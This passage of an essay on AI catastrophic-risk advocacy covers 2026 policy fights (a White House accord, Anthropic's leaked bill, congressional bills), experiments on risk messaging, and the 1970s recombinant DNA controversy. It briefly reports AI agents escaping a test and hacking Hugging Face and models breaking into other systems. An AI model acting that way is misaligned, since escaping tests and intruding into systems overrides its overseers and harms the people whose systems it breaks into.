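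Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

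The accord includes only one of the three things the safety groups had asked for two weeks earlier, outside evaluation, and makes it voluntary. It leaves state laws alone, and it has the companies develop safety standards together, which the groups had specifically opposed.

In early December the White House gave the companies until December 31 to hire their outside auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. A fixed date makes it easier to see whether a company has kept its word. Under the accord, the government can complain if a company hasn't, but can't fine it.

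### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had meanwhile been showing lawmakers its own draft bill, which leaked and was published by Politico on 16 October. The bill would require outside evaluators to assess models for catastrophic risk, but the evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that the draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. California's SB 53 uses the same figures. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators. The judge would have to consider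 the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

The draft would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, credits the draft with good provisions on security, containment failures and the automation of AI research, but judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July, when the subject was less prominent. Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic's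 head of federal affairs replied that the preemption language was "not precise enough", and that the company promised to revise it.

Five weeks earlier, Anthropic's head of alignment science had said that AI could kill all humans. California's 2025 law had already shown that legislators can keep language about catastrophe in a law while cutting the duties it imposes. Anthropic's draft shows that a company can do the same. Some of its staff were willing to give alarming warnings loudly, but that gave its lobbyists no particular reason to ask for a strong law.

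### The election and the December bills

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Smith notes that AI was rarely the main issue of the campaign, so the result does not show how voters judged the warnings. Investors nonetheless expected consequences, and technology shares lost about $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote.

By 4 December, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

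- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, from Trahan, relies on independent organisations to verify models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Regulators could limit how fast a company's models improve and require it to keep people in charge of AI research. Most of this would start only after 18 months.

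Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act the strongest bills so far, and find it remarkable that none of the three would override stronger state laws. In September, nearly every bill with a chance of passing had included preemption. The coalition's letter had asked for this change, but the election explains it at least as well, because Democrats are about to control both chambers and have less need to offer preemption in exchange for Republican votes.

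### Commitments, polarisation and the calendar

The congressional calendar explains most of what happened in September. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy, who wanted to pass his own bill, said a general AI law would be "impossible" before the election and probably afterwards too. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect any bill to reach a vote. House members had four days left, which was too little time for any version of Coxon's message to produce a law.

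However, congressional leaders choose the calendar. Johnson could have kept the House in session, as Luna wanted, and the PATRIOT Act shows that Congress can act within weeks. More often, Congress is slow even after a crisis. Solender's examples of bipartisan laws that followed the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol begin with an infrastructure law that Congress passed in November 2021, ten months after the attack. Three weeks, or even three months, is too soon to judge the 2026 warnings by what Congress has passed.

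The order of events counts against the darker view that the warnings let Trump substitute a pact for a law, though it doesn't rule out that they split the parties. Early on 29 September, hours before the pact was signed, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Thune–Klobuchar negotiations were at a standstill. Cruz was frustrated that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. The negotiators had disagreed about how far to go since at least 11 September, three days before Trump's posts. Some Republicans may have held back because they knew a White House meeting was coming, but there is nothing about this in the reporting.

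The charge of polarisation has more merit. Obernolte, the leading Republican on the FRONTIER Act in July, has not formally signed on to the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. But a partisan split already looked likely before anyone at Anthropic resigned. In June, Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) predicted that if Democrats won the House, their own framework would probably replace her deal with Obernolte. Trump had also been trying to override state AI laws since 2025, when very few people involved in that dispute were talking about extinction.

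On the most favorable reading, the warnings won commitments that silence would not have, and the dates partly support this. Trump went from "hoax" to a signed accord on audits in 15 days, a step that the summer's escapes and the July letter had not moved him to take. But after Coxon's post, industry leaders spent a weekend calling for a slower pace and AI shares fell worldwide on the Monday, so the White House also had a falling market to respond to. The accord's clause about models breaking into other systems clearly comes from the incidents. Without Coxon, a similar accord might have come a few months later, or after the next accident.

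None of these commitments is a binding rule, so they don't settle whether speaking out helped or backfired. A backfire in 2026 looks unlikely, because the negotiators would have been just as divided, and faced the same recess, if the staff had stayed silent. The risk is larger in 2027, when any bill that Democrats pass will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Having called the danger a hoax, Trump will find it harder to sign than if he had merely been unconvinced. His own accord may make signing easier, since it already includes a statement that its terms might one day become law.

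## Experiments on how the public and legislators respond to catastrophic-risk messages

None of the campaigns since 2023, including ControlAI's briefings, had a comparison group. Experiments create one by randomly assigning people to receive different messages. Researchers have run several on AI, but nearly all tested members of the public rather than the legislators who vote on bills.

### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

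Critics of the 2023 warnings said talk of extinction would distract people from harms AI was already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and the second had equal numbers of Americans and Britons.

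One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present problems, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they all read alike. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

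| Effect of the extinction headlines on | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
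| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, a few will look true by chance, so the p-values are adjusted to account for this. By convention, researchers treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not reliably lower their concern about present harms. The only result that suggested distraction was a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the threshold, and the larger third experiment found no such drop. The data support little more than Hoes's conclusion in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense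 of present problems.

That answers the distraction claim for individuals but not for institutions. A committee with one free hearing slot has to choose between two dangers, even though a person can worry about both at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. An online survey can't test for this effect in cases like the EU's code of practice, which has a short list of compulsory risks.

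How people present the danger may matter too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) acknowledges that talk of extinction could distract from present harms if it is very abstract, concerns only future systems and explicitly plays down those harms. Advocates can fairly easily avoid playing down present harms.

### Which messages people say would move them

Campaigners who want to start with everyday harms rely most on *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Respondents saw each message about three times on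 average.

In maximum difference scaling, people must pick the best and worst messages from a set. If they rated each message separately, many would call all of them important. A message scores zero if people pick it as best and worst equally often.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction, which scored modestly. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six.

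This is compatible with what Hoes and Gilardi found, because a message can be weak without doing any damage. Suppose 3 people in 100 would sign a petition without hearing any message, 5 after one about extinction, and 12 after one about jobs. The extinction message would rank last, but it would still add two signatures, and it need not make anyone care less about jobs. Participants in the Zurich experiments also rated existential harm as less likely than present harms, and people who think a danger is unlikely will naturally say that it wouldn't move them to act.

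The main limit of the ranking is that every group saw a message, so it can't show whether any message backfired. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that building a popular movement around catastrophic risk would probably be "difficult, or even counterproductive". Their test supports "difficult" but not "counterproductive", because one of the six themes had to come last even if none backfired.

Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour. In the focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The jobs theme may therefore produce fewer calls to Congress than its winning score suggests. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme. One badly received message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and different messages about extinction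 might have scored differently.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked third, a result that has received less attention than it deserves. An AI-assisted biological attack is the kind of catastrophic risk that frontier AI laws address, and both of Scott Wiener's California bills listed such weapons first among the harms they defined. These messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, whose representatives' votes a safety bill often still needs. A campaigner could conclude from this test that she should keep talking about catastrophic risk but raise weapons before extinction.

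Trippenbach and colleagues explain the ranking partly by how distant the risks feel. People remember and respond to information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. They acknowledge that they inferred this from work on other subjects. A climate experiment gives some reason to doubt that making a risk feel closer is enough. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), some of the 1,654 participants read a letter from a hypothetical person in the future or from their own future child, while others read a factual climate report. The letters raised neither support for climate policy nor donations to a reforestation charity, and the letter from the child did no better than the one from a stranger.

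Being specific can also backfire. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* found that voters leaned against the use of AI in war when asked about it in general terms, but a plurality supported its use when the pollsters described AI processing targeting data in Iran.

### Emails to state legislators

The best experiment on lawmakers predates ChatGPT. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a non-partisan think tank to send six versions of an email, at random, to about 7,300 American state legislators (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Some versions told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and some only described the think tank. The emails also emphasised either economic and geopolitical competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police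 wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error.

The Schiffs counted an office as engaged if someone clicked through to the material, signed up for a webinar or attended one. According to the abstract of their article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, compared with the plain description. The difference between the two was too small to matter. Ethical messages also did as well as economic ones in both parties.

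These increases are relative, so if 50 of 1,000 offices had responded to the plain email, a 34% rise would mean 67 responses. A click is also weak evidence of how a legislator would vote, and in many offices an aide would have clicked.

Extinction was not among the subjects of the emails, so these results are not evidence about it. A story about one man worked as well as technical facts, which counts against the common advice that legislators want sober facts on a technical subject. But in 2021 a legislator could still find an email about AI novel. By the autumn of 2026 she had probably heard the extinction argument, might already have voted on an AI bill, and might know that her party's president calls the danger a hoax.

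Newer research on lawmakers has mostly examined other questions. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to learn how the parties come to disagree about a new issue. They did not vary the message. Nobody seems to have repeated the email experiment with an extinction warning in the email.

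### Message tests in 2026

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views of it, and found little effect. To check that reading could change anyone's mind in one sitting, they also gave some people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. They analysed the answers 97 Americans gave before and after reading it.

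The results are given as Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a real change than no change, but not how large the change was. Belief that AI is good for society fell, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, and so did confidence in safety testing, with a factor of about 37. The result on loss of control was inconclusive, perhaps partly because the questions before and after were different. The evidence leaned against any change in how much responsibility people put on developers.

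The fall in confidence in testing should worry advocates, because mandatory testing is central to most frontier AI bills. A reader who decides that AI is too dangerous for tests to make it safe might want a ban, or might decide that a testing law is pointless. Hou and colleagues did not ask about laws, so their study does not show which reaction is more likely.

In March, Nate Soares, who argues that advocates should speak bluntly, gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard, answered a moderator's objections for 35 more and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which he wrote with the moderator, reports that the average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among 89 attendees. Most (61%) gave the same answer both times. The average rose by 12 points among the 15 people who knew little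 about the subject and fell by 4 among the 10 self-described experts, only two of whom changed their answers.

There was no control group, and the audience had chosen to come. The difference between newcomers and experts is still plausible, since people learn less from an argument they have already heard. A first briefing may have the most effect on legislators who know little about AI.

Two other tests come closer to campaign work. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, American voters showed the highest net agreement with statements about the worth of working people and the power of a rich elite. Agreement with a statement doesn't show that it changes anyone's mind, but the result fits the strong results for messages about jobs a few months earlier.

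*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, describes separate focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, held in late July and August. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. One order of argument worked with all four groups. It began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved to the OpenAI agents that had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe.

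If the Engagious focus-group findings hold up, campaigners face less of a choice between jobs and catastrophic risk than they think, because they can open with jobs and bring up catastrophe a few minutes later. But focus groups are small, and Engagious did not randomly assign some listeners to a version without the ending about catastrophe. That ending may have made the message more persuasive, or listeners may have tolerated it because they already liked the rest.

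The last of these groups met on 20 August, 19 days before Jacob Coxon's resignation post. No one appears to have published a test of the same messages on comparable people before and after the post. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% of Americans concerned about a threat to human survival, but it doesn't show which message would move them. Repeating the 18-message test of October 2025 would take two days of fieldwork and would show whether extinction still ranks last, now that Anthropic staff have talked about it and AI agents have broken into real systems.

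### Repeated warnings and false alarms

All these tests measured the effect of one exposure, but a campaign repeats its message for years. Some campaigners already worried in 2023 that people would stop listening if no catastrophe followed. Nobody has tested this directly for AI, and the closest evidence comes from weather warnings.

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher. They took this to mean residents had learned to ignore the warnings.

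Surveys of residents have produced mixed results. In 2015 Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. But JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states in 2019 and found that a county's false-alarm record did not predict whether people took shelter. Both teams found that residents had little idea how often their local warnings were wrong. So if false alarms do make people less likely to respond, it probably isn't because people keep an accurate count of them.

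The comparison with AI is loose. Residents know within the hour whether a tornado came, while a warning that AI could cause extinction some day may never look false. A warning with a date can look false once the date passes. Coxon reported that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and if that hasn't happened by January 2031, opponents of regulation will be able to quote him. Few people will remember that he reported it could happen, not that it would. The warning would look just as false if laws had prevented the catastrophe.

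In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes wrong. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference to whether they followed the advice. Telling them the probability of frost made them more likely to follow it, and they made better decisions. Stating probabilities may also help advocates. An advocate who says there is a 10% chance of disaster within ten years isn't proved wrong if no disaster occurs. She also gives legislators a reason to act that doesn't depend on certainty, much as the California experts did in their report to Newsom.

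Congress reacted strongly in September 2026, which is weak evidence against warning fatigue, but fatigue might have set in without that summer's accidents.

### Whether an extreme group helps a moderate one

Some advocates hope that groups demanding a ban on superintelligence make testing and audits look reasonable. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in 2022 in two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. In each experiment, all participants read about the same moderate group, and some also read about a radical group in the same movement.

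People supported a moderate group more when another group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Compared with that group, the moderate group looked less radical, and people identified with it more. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

That last result matters for AI because the groups that ask for the most extreme policies mostly use ordinary methods. ControlAI meets with MPs, and Soares writes books. On this evidence, their demands would not make a milder group more popular. Violence or sabotage might, but the experiments measured sympathy for an organisation, not how a legislature would react to an attack on a data centre. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff also found in 2020 that extreme protest tactics lower support for the movement that uses them.

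Some support comes from outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The researchers couldn't choose who heard about the protest, so something else may explain the link. This study, too, concerned radical tactics.

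An extreme demand could still help in negotiations, where legislators compare bills rather than groups. Anthropic praised SB 53 by contrasting it with the mandates in SB 1047. Nobody has tested whether such a comparison wins votes, or whether opponents treat the moderate bill as the first step towards the extreme one.

### Testing when a message arrives

None of these AI experiments varied the stage of the legislative process at which people heard a message, and hardly any measured an outcome that a legislator would notice. Petition signatures would be one such outcome. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot and could then sign a real petition. Signatures went to the petition website with the signers' names and email addresses. A similar experiment on AI safety could compare how many people sign after a conversation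 about extinction and after one about jobs.

There is also a precedent for experiments on legislators. The political scientist Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center that he had worked for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, where he met about 75 members and briefed them on real bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and randomly assigned which members received information about each. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) used this design to test an assumption of most lobbying theories, that information changes which proposals legislators support.

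An experiment on timing could follow the same plan. Advocates would choose frontier AI bills in several states and randomly divide the legislators into four groups:

| | Briefing before the committee hearing | Briefing in the week before the final vote |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyberattacks and weapons only** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **The same, plus extinction** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

All four groups would hear about the same bill for the same length of time, and briefers would answer honestly if anyone in the first two groups asked about extinction. The researchers would then record who co-sponsored the bill, who tried to weaken it and how each member voted. Herweg's distinction between agenda and decision windows suggests that mentioning extinction might win early interest but lose late votes. If so, group 3 would do better than group 1, and group 4 would do worse than group 2.

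Experiments on legislators are difficult because they need so many participants. If votes were otherwise about even, a study would need roughly 800 legislators to have an 80% chance of detecting that mentioning extinction shifts support by 10 percentage points. To detect that the shift is 10 points larger at one stage than at the other, it would need about 3,100, over 40% of all state legislators in the country. Because members of a party tend to vote together, the required number is even higher.

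Legislators talk to each other, so a member of group 1 may hear the extinction argument from a colleague in group 3. If the argument leads companies to lobby harder, they will lobby the whole chamber, and comparing legislators within it would miss the backfire. To detect it, researchers would have to give every legislator in a state the same message and compare states. With 25 states in each group and a 20% chance of passage without the extinction argument, they could reliably detect an effect only if the argument raised that chance to about 55%.

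A smaller experiment would still be worth running. ControlAI could randomly choose which lawmakers on its list to brief this month and which to brief after the next vote. Even 200 lawmakers would be enough to detect a large effect on co-sponsorship, and the group would only have to reorder meetings it already plans to hold.

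## Scientists' warnings about recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1978

In the 1970s, biologists gave an early warning about their own technique, recombinant DNA, and half a century later we know what happened. Experiments that test messages last only minutes, and the warnings about AI are too recent for anyone to know their outcome.

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have cut from different sources and joined together. Researchers can put it into a bacterium, which copies it every time the cell divides. Most used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. They worried that an altered strain might escape and spread antibiotic resistance, a toxin or genes that cause cancer, although no such accident had happened.

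### From a phone call to a moratorium

In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, to object to an experiment. Berg's laboratory planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment that autumn, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, from 1975 to 1981.

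Other researchers soon made the technique much easier. At the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described joining genes from two bacterial plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that copy themselves. Two listeners asked for a discussion of the hazards. The chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, had half a day of the meeting left and gave the subject about half an hour. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. They also voted to publish their request, and *Science* printed the letter in September.

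The Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter of their own, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid

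They also asked NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

Scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The 2023 AI pause letter had no such success, probably in large part because of who signed it. Boyer and several other signatories of the 1974 letter gave up experiments they could have done themselves, while most people who signed the pause letter were asking others to stop. Berg's group also named the experiments precisely and promised a meeting within months, so laboratories knew what they were giving up and roughly for how long.

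### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists, some 90 of them American, met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

The scientists agreed on little. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed Berg's letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without strict categories of forbidden work. Specialists in viruses, plasmids and animal cells each suspected that outsiders would restrict their field. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained who might be liable for an accident, and one suggested that the secretary of labor could end up with the final say over their experiments. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had started.

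The organisers wrote a statement overnight recommending that most work resume, with precautions matched to the risk, and that some experiments wait. At noon the next day only four or five people voted against it, one of them because he had not seen the final wording. NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules a day later.

The full NIH guidelines followed on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and exit showers (P4). They also set three levels of biological containment, the middle of which required *E. coli* so weakened that about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

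NIH funded the vast majority of this research and could withdraw its money from anyone who broke the guidelines. The guidelines therefore worked much like law in universities, though private companies did not depend on NIH grants.

### What the organisers left out

The meeting dealt almost entirely with how to keep dangerous organisms inside a laboratory. Berg had favoured that approach from the start. Cobb (2025) recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that students at a 1971 summer school in Sicily argued about the ethics of genetic engineering until midnight, while Berg would have preferred to talk about health hazards.

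The scientists at Asilomar did not debate biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and leading campaigner against such weapons, was absent. The scientists also did not take up an open letter from the activist group Science for the People, which molecular biologists were among those to sign. The letter said the profession could not wisely regulate the technique alone, and asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say.

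The historian Susan Wright thinks the organisers of the Asilomar meeting had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses. Biosafety Now's *Spineless Again* quotes her view that they designed the meeting to support an existing decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls, and that larger questions would have got in the way. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers there, told the scientists that weighing the risks and benefits was "a social decision".

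The omissions look worse now than they did then. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, points out that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme that involved members of its friendly delegation. Berg had also learned a few weeks earlier, to his horror, that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco were secretly seeking a patent on a key technique. Cobb argues that if this had come out, the scientists' offer to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

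The case for a narrow agenda is that the meeting had less than four days to reach a decision. The recent Biological Weapons Convention also seemed to have dealt with weapons. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, warned in his opening talk that if the participants couldn't agree, they had nobody else to turn to. Sheldon Krimsky, who has criticised the choice of participants and the lack of public involvement, concedes that the organisers might have lost control of the issues if the process had been more open.

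A fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025 tried the opposite approach. Three hundred people from six continents discussed weapons, artificial cells, AI, the environment and economic justice, and produced 27 separate statements but no common position. This gives some support to the 1975 organisers' approach, although the participants in 2025 were not waiting for permission to restart experiments.

This was probably not strategic silence on Berg's part. He had corresponded with the bioethicist Leon Kass and knew the ethical questions well, but there is no sign that he thought they were a reason for stricter rules and hid that view. He and his fellow organisers controlled which questions the meeting would answer, but that is different from withholding an argument they believed.

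### Hearings and a moratorium in Cambridge

The narrow agenda lasted four days. Newspapers that had paid little attention to recombinant DNA then ran alarming headlines, as Time's *Doomsday* describes. Two months later, Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts held hearings. He complained that the scientists "were making public policy" in private, according to *Germ Line Gene Editing*.

In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who liked fighting with the university, suggested that its scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. The city council held its first hearing on 23 June, the day NIH issued its guidelines. At the second, on 7 July, it voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council later extended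 the moratorium by four months.

The Cambridge City Council also set up a review board of residents, among them a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The city manager rejected a proposal to give seats to known supporters and opponents of the research. After more than 100 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some local additions. In February 1977 the council voted down Mayor Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and unanimously passed the board's rules. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* noted that even Vellucci voted for them.

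The residents spent months studying the evidence and settled on rules close to the scientists' own. They also made these rules legally binding in the city, which NIH had not done. This is only one city, but it is evidence against the fear that public involvement would lead to a ban. Researchers in one Harvard laboratory said that, without the delay, they could have pursued a discovery that a Californian group announced in the spring of 1977.

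### Why the federal bills failed

Other towns began considering their own rules, and members of Congress wanted a national law. By 1978 they had introduced 16 bills, according to *An Absolute Good?* (2025), an article in the history-of-science magazine Distillations. An early proposal from Representative Richard Ottinger would have punished violations of the NIH guidelines with fines of up to $50,000 and prison. The table shows the three main attempts.

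| | Who would regulate | Stricter local rules | Other provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's Senate bill, 1977 | New 11-member commission, with six non-biologists | Allowed | Licences, federal inspectors, fines of up to $10,000 a day |
| House bill, 1977 | Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare | Only if necessary to protect health or the environment | Substantial powers for local biohazard committees |
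| Interim House bill, 1978 | The same secretary | As in the 1977 House bill | Fines of $5,000; a study commission; expiry after two years |

Scientists organised against Kennedy's bill. *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* (Fields, August 1977) reported that Harlyn Halvorson, a Brandeis University biologist, had brought more than two dozen scientific groups together behind a set of principles for any law. The groups objected to a new bureaucracy and to giving non-biologists a majority on the commission, but found most of the House bill acceptable.

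Harvard and two other universities formed a group called "Friends of DNA", which sent a monthly newsletter to about 75 universities and hired a lobbyist. Harvard cared most about preemption of local rules, because it did not want another city council to stop its research. According to Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*, Harvard withdrew its support from the House bill when an amendment weakened preemption, and one of its lobbyists then wrote a replacement at a committee chairman's request. Environmental groups lobbied hard on the other side. Kennedy wanted to protect local rules, but Senate aides thought his bill couldn't pass without preempting some of them.

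Burke Zimmerman, who worked on the legislation for a House subcommittee, agreed that scientists had lobbied hard but thought many of them misunderstood administrative law. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memo on the 1978 bill, he also blamed the bills' detail, which gave members so many small provisions to amend that the effort lost momentum. He added that nobody had disputed the safety standards themselves. Every serious version of the legislation would have applied the NIH guidelines to everyone.

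Congress probably did not find the warnings too frightening to accept. Legislators disagreed about who should enforce the rules and whether cities could add to them. They could also let a bill die knowing that most laboratories would still have to follow NIH's guidelines to keep their grants. The agency's quick action in 1976 probably made a statute seem less urgent.

A scientific meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 convinced researchers that the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, posed no serious risk of turning into an epidemic germ. In February 1978 Berg drafted a revision of his 1974 letter, citing more than 250 studies with "no indication of harm". He never published it, because Kennedy dropped his bill and the pressure for a law faded.

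Fading attention fits the issue-attention cycle, but its effect is hard to separate from the other causes. The bills had already stalled by the autumn of 1977, when the universities were lobbying hardest, and a House committee still approved one in 1978. Lobbying and the dispute over preemption therefore seem to be the main reasons the bills failed. The new evidence then gave legislators a respectable reason not to try again.

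### What the warning achieved, and who regretted it

NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978, especially for work with *E. coli*, and by January 1980 it had moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist, complained that the agency was weakening the guidelines "without any scientific criteria whatsoever". But they were still in force about three decades later, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

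If the measure is whether it hurt the chances of a binding rule, the warning did not backfire. Without it, NIH would have had little reason to write guidelines in 1976, and Congress would not have considered the bills it later abandoned. But the warning turned out badly for scientists who had hoped to settle the matter among themselves. Berg spent years testifying against laws that his letter had helped inspire, and told a senator that the experience had become "nightmarish and disastrous". When a television interviewer asked him in 1977 whether he would do it again, he said he didn't know. Watson called himself a "jackass" for having signed the letter.

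In 1981 a congressional advisory office found the early fears of dangerous new microbes largely ill-founded, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics*. Watson could claim this proved him right, but Fredrickson is right that critics must judge Asilomar by what people knew in 1975, even though he has an interest in saying so because his agency wrote the rules. Berg and his colleagues had said they didn't know whether the new microbes would be dangerous, asked for a temporary halt and proposed a way to find out. Because they hadn't predicted an epidemic, they could change their minds without having been wrong. Berg later grew proud of Asilomar, and Baltimore thought things "would have been a lot worse" without it.

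### Where the likeness to AI fails

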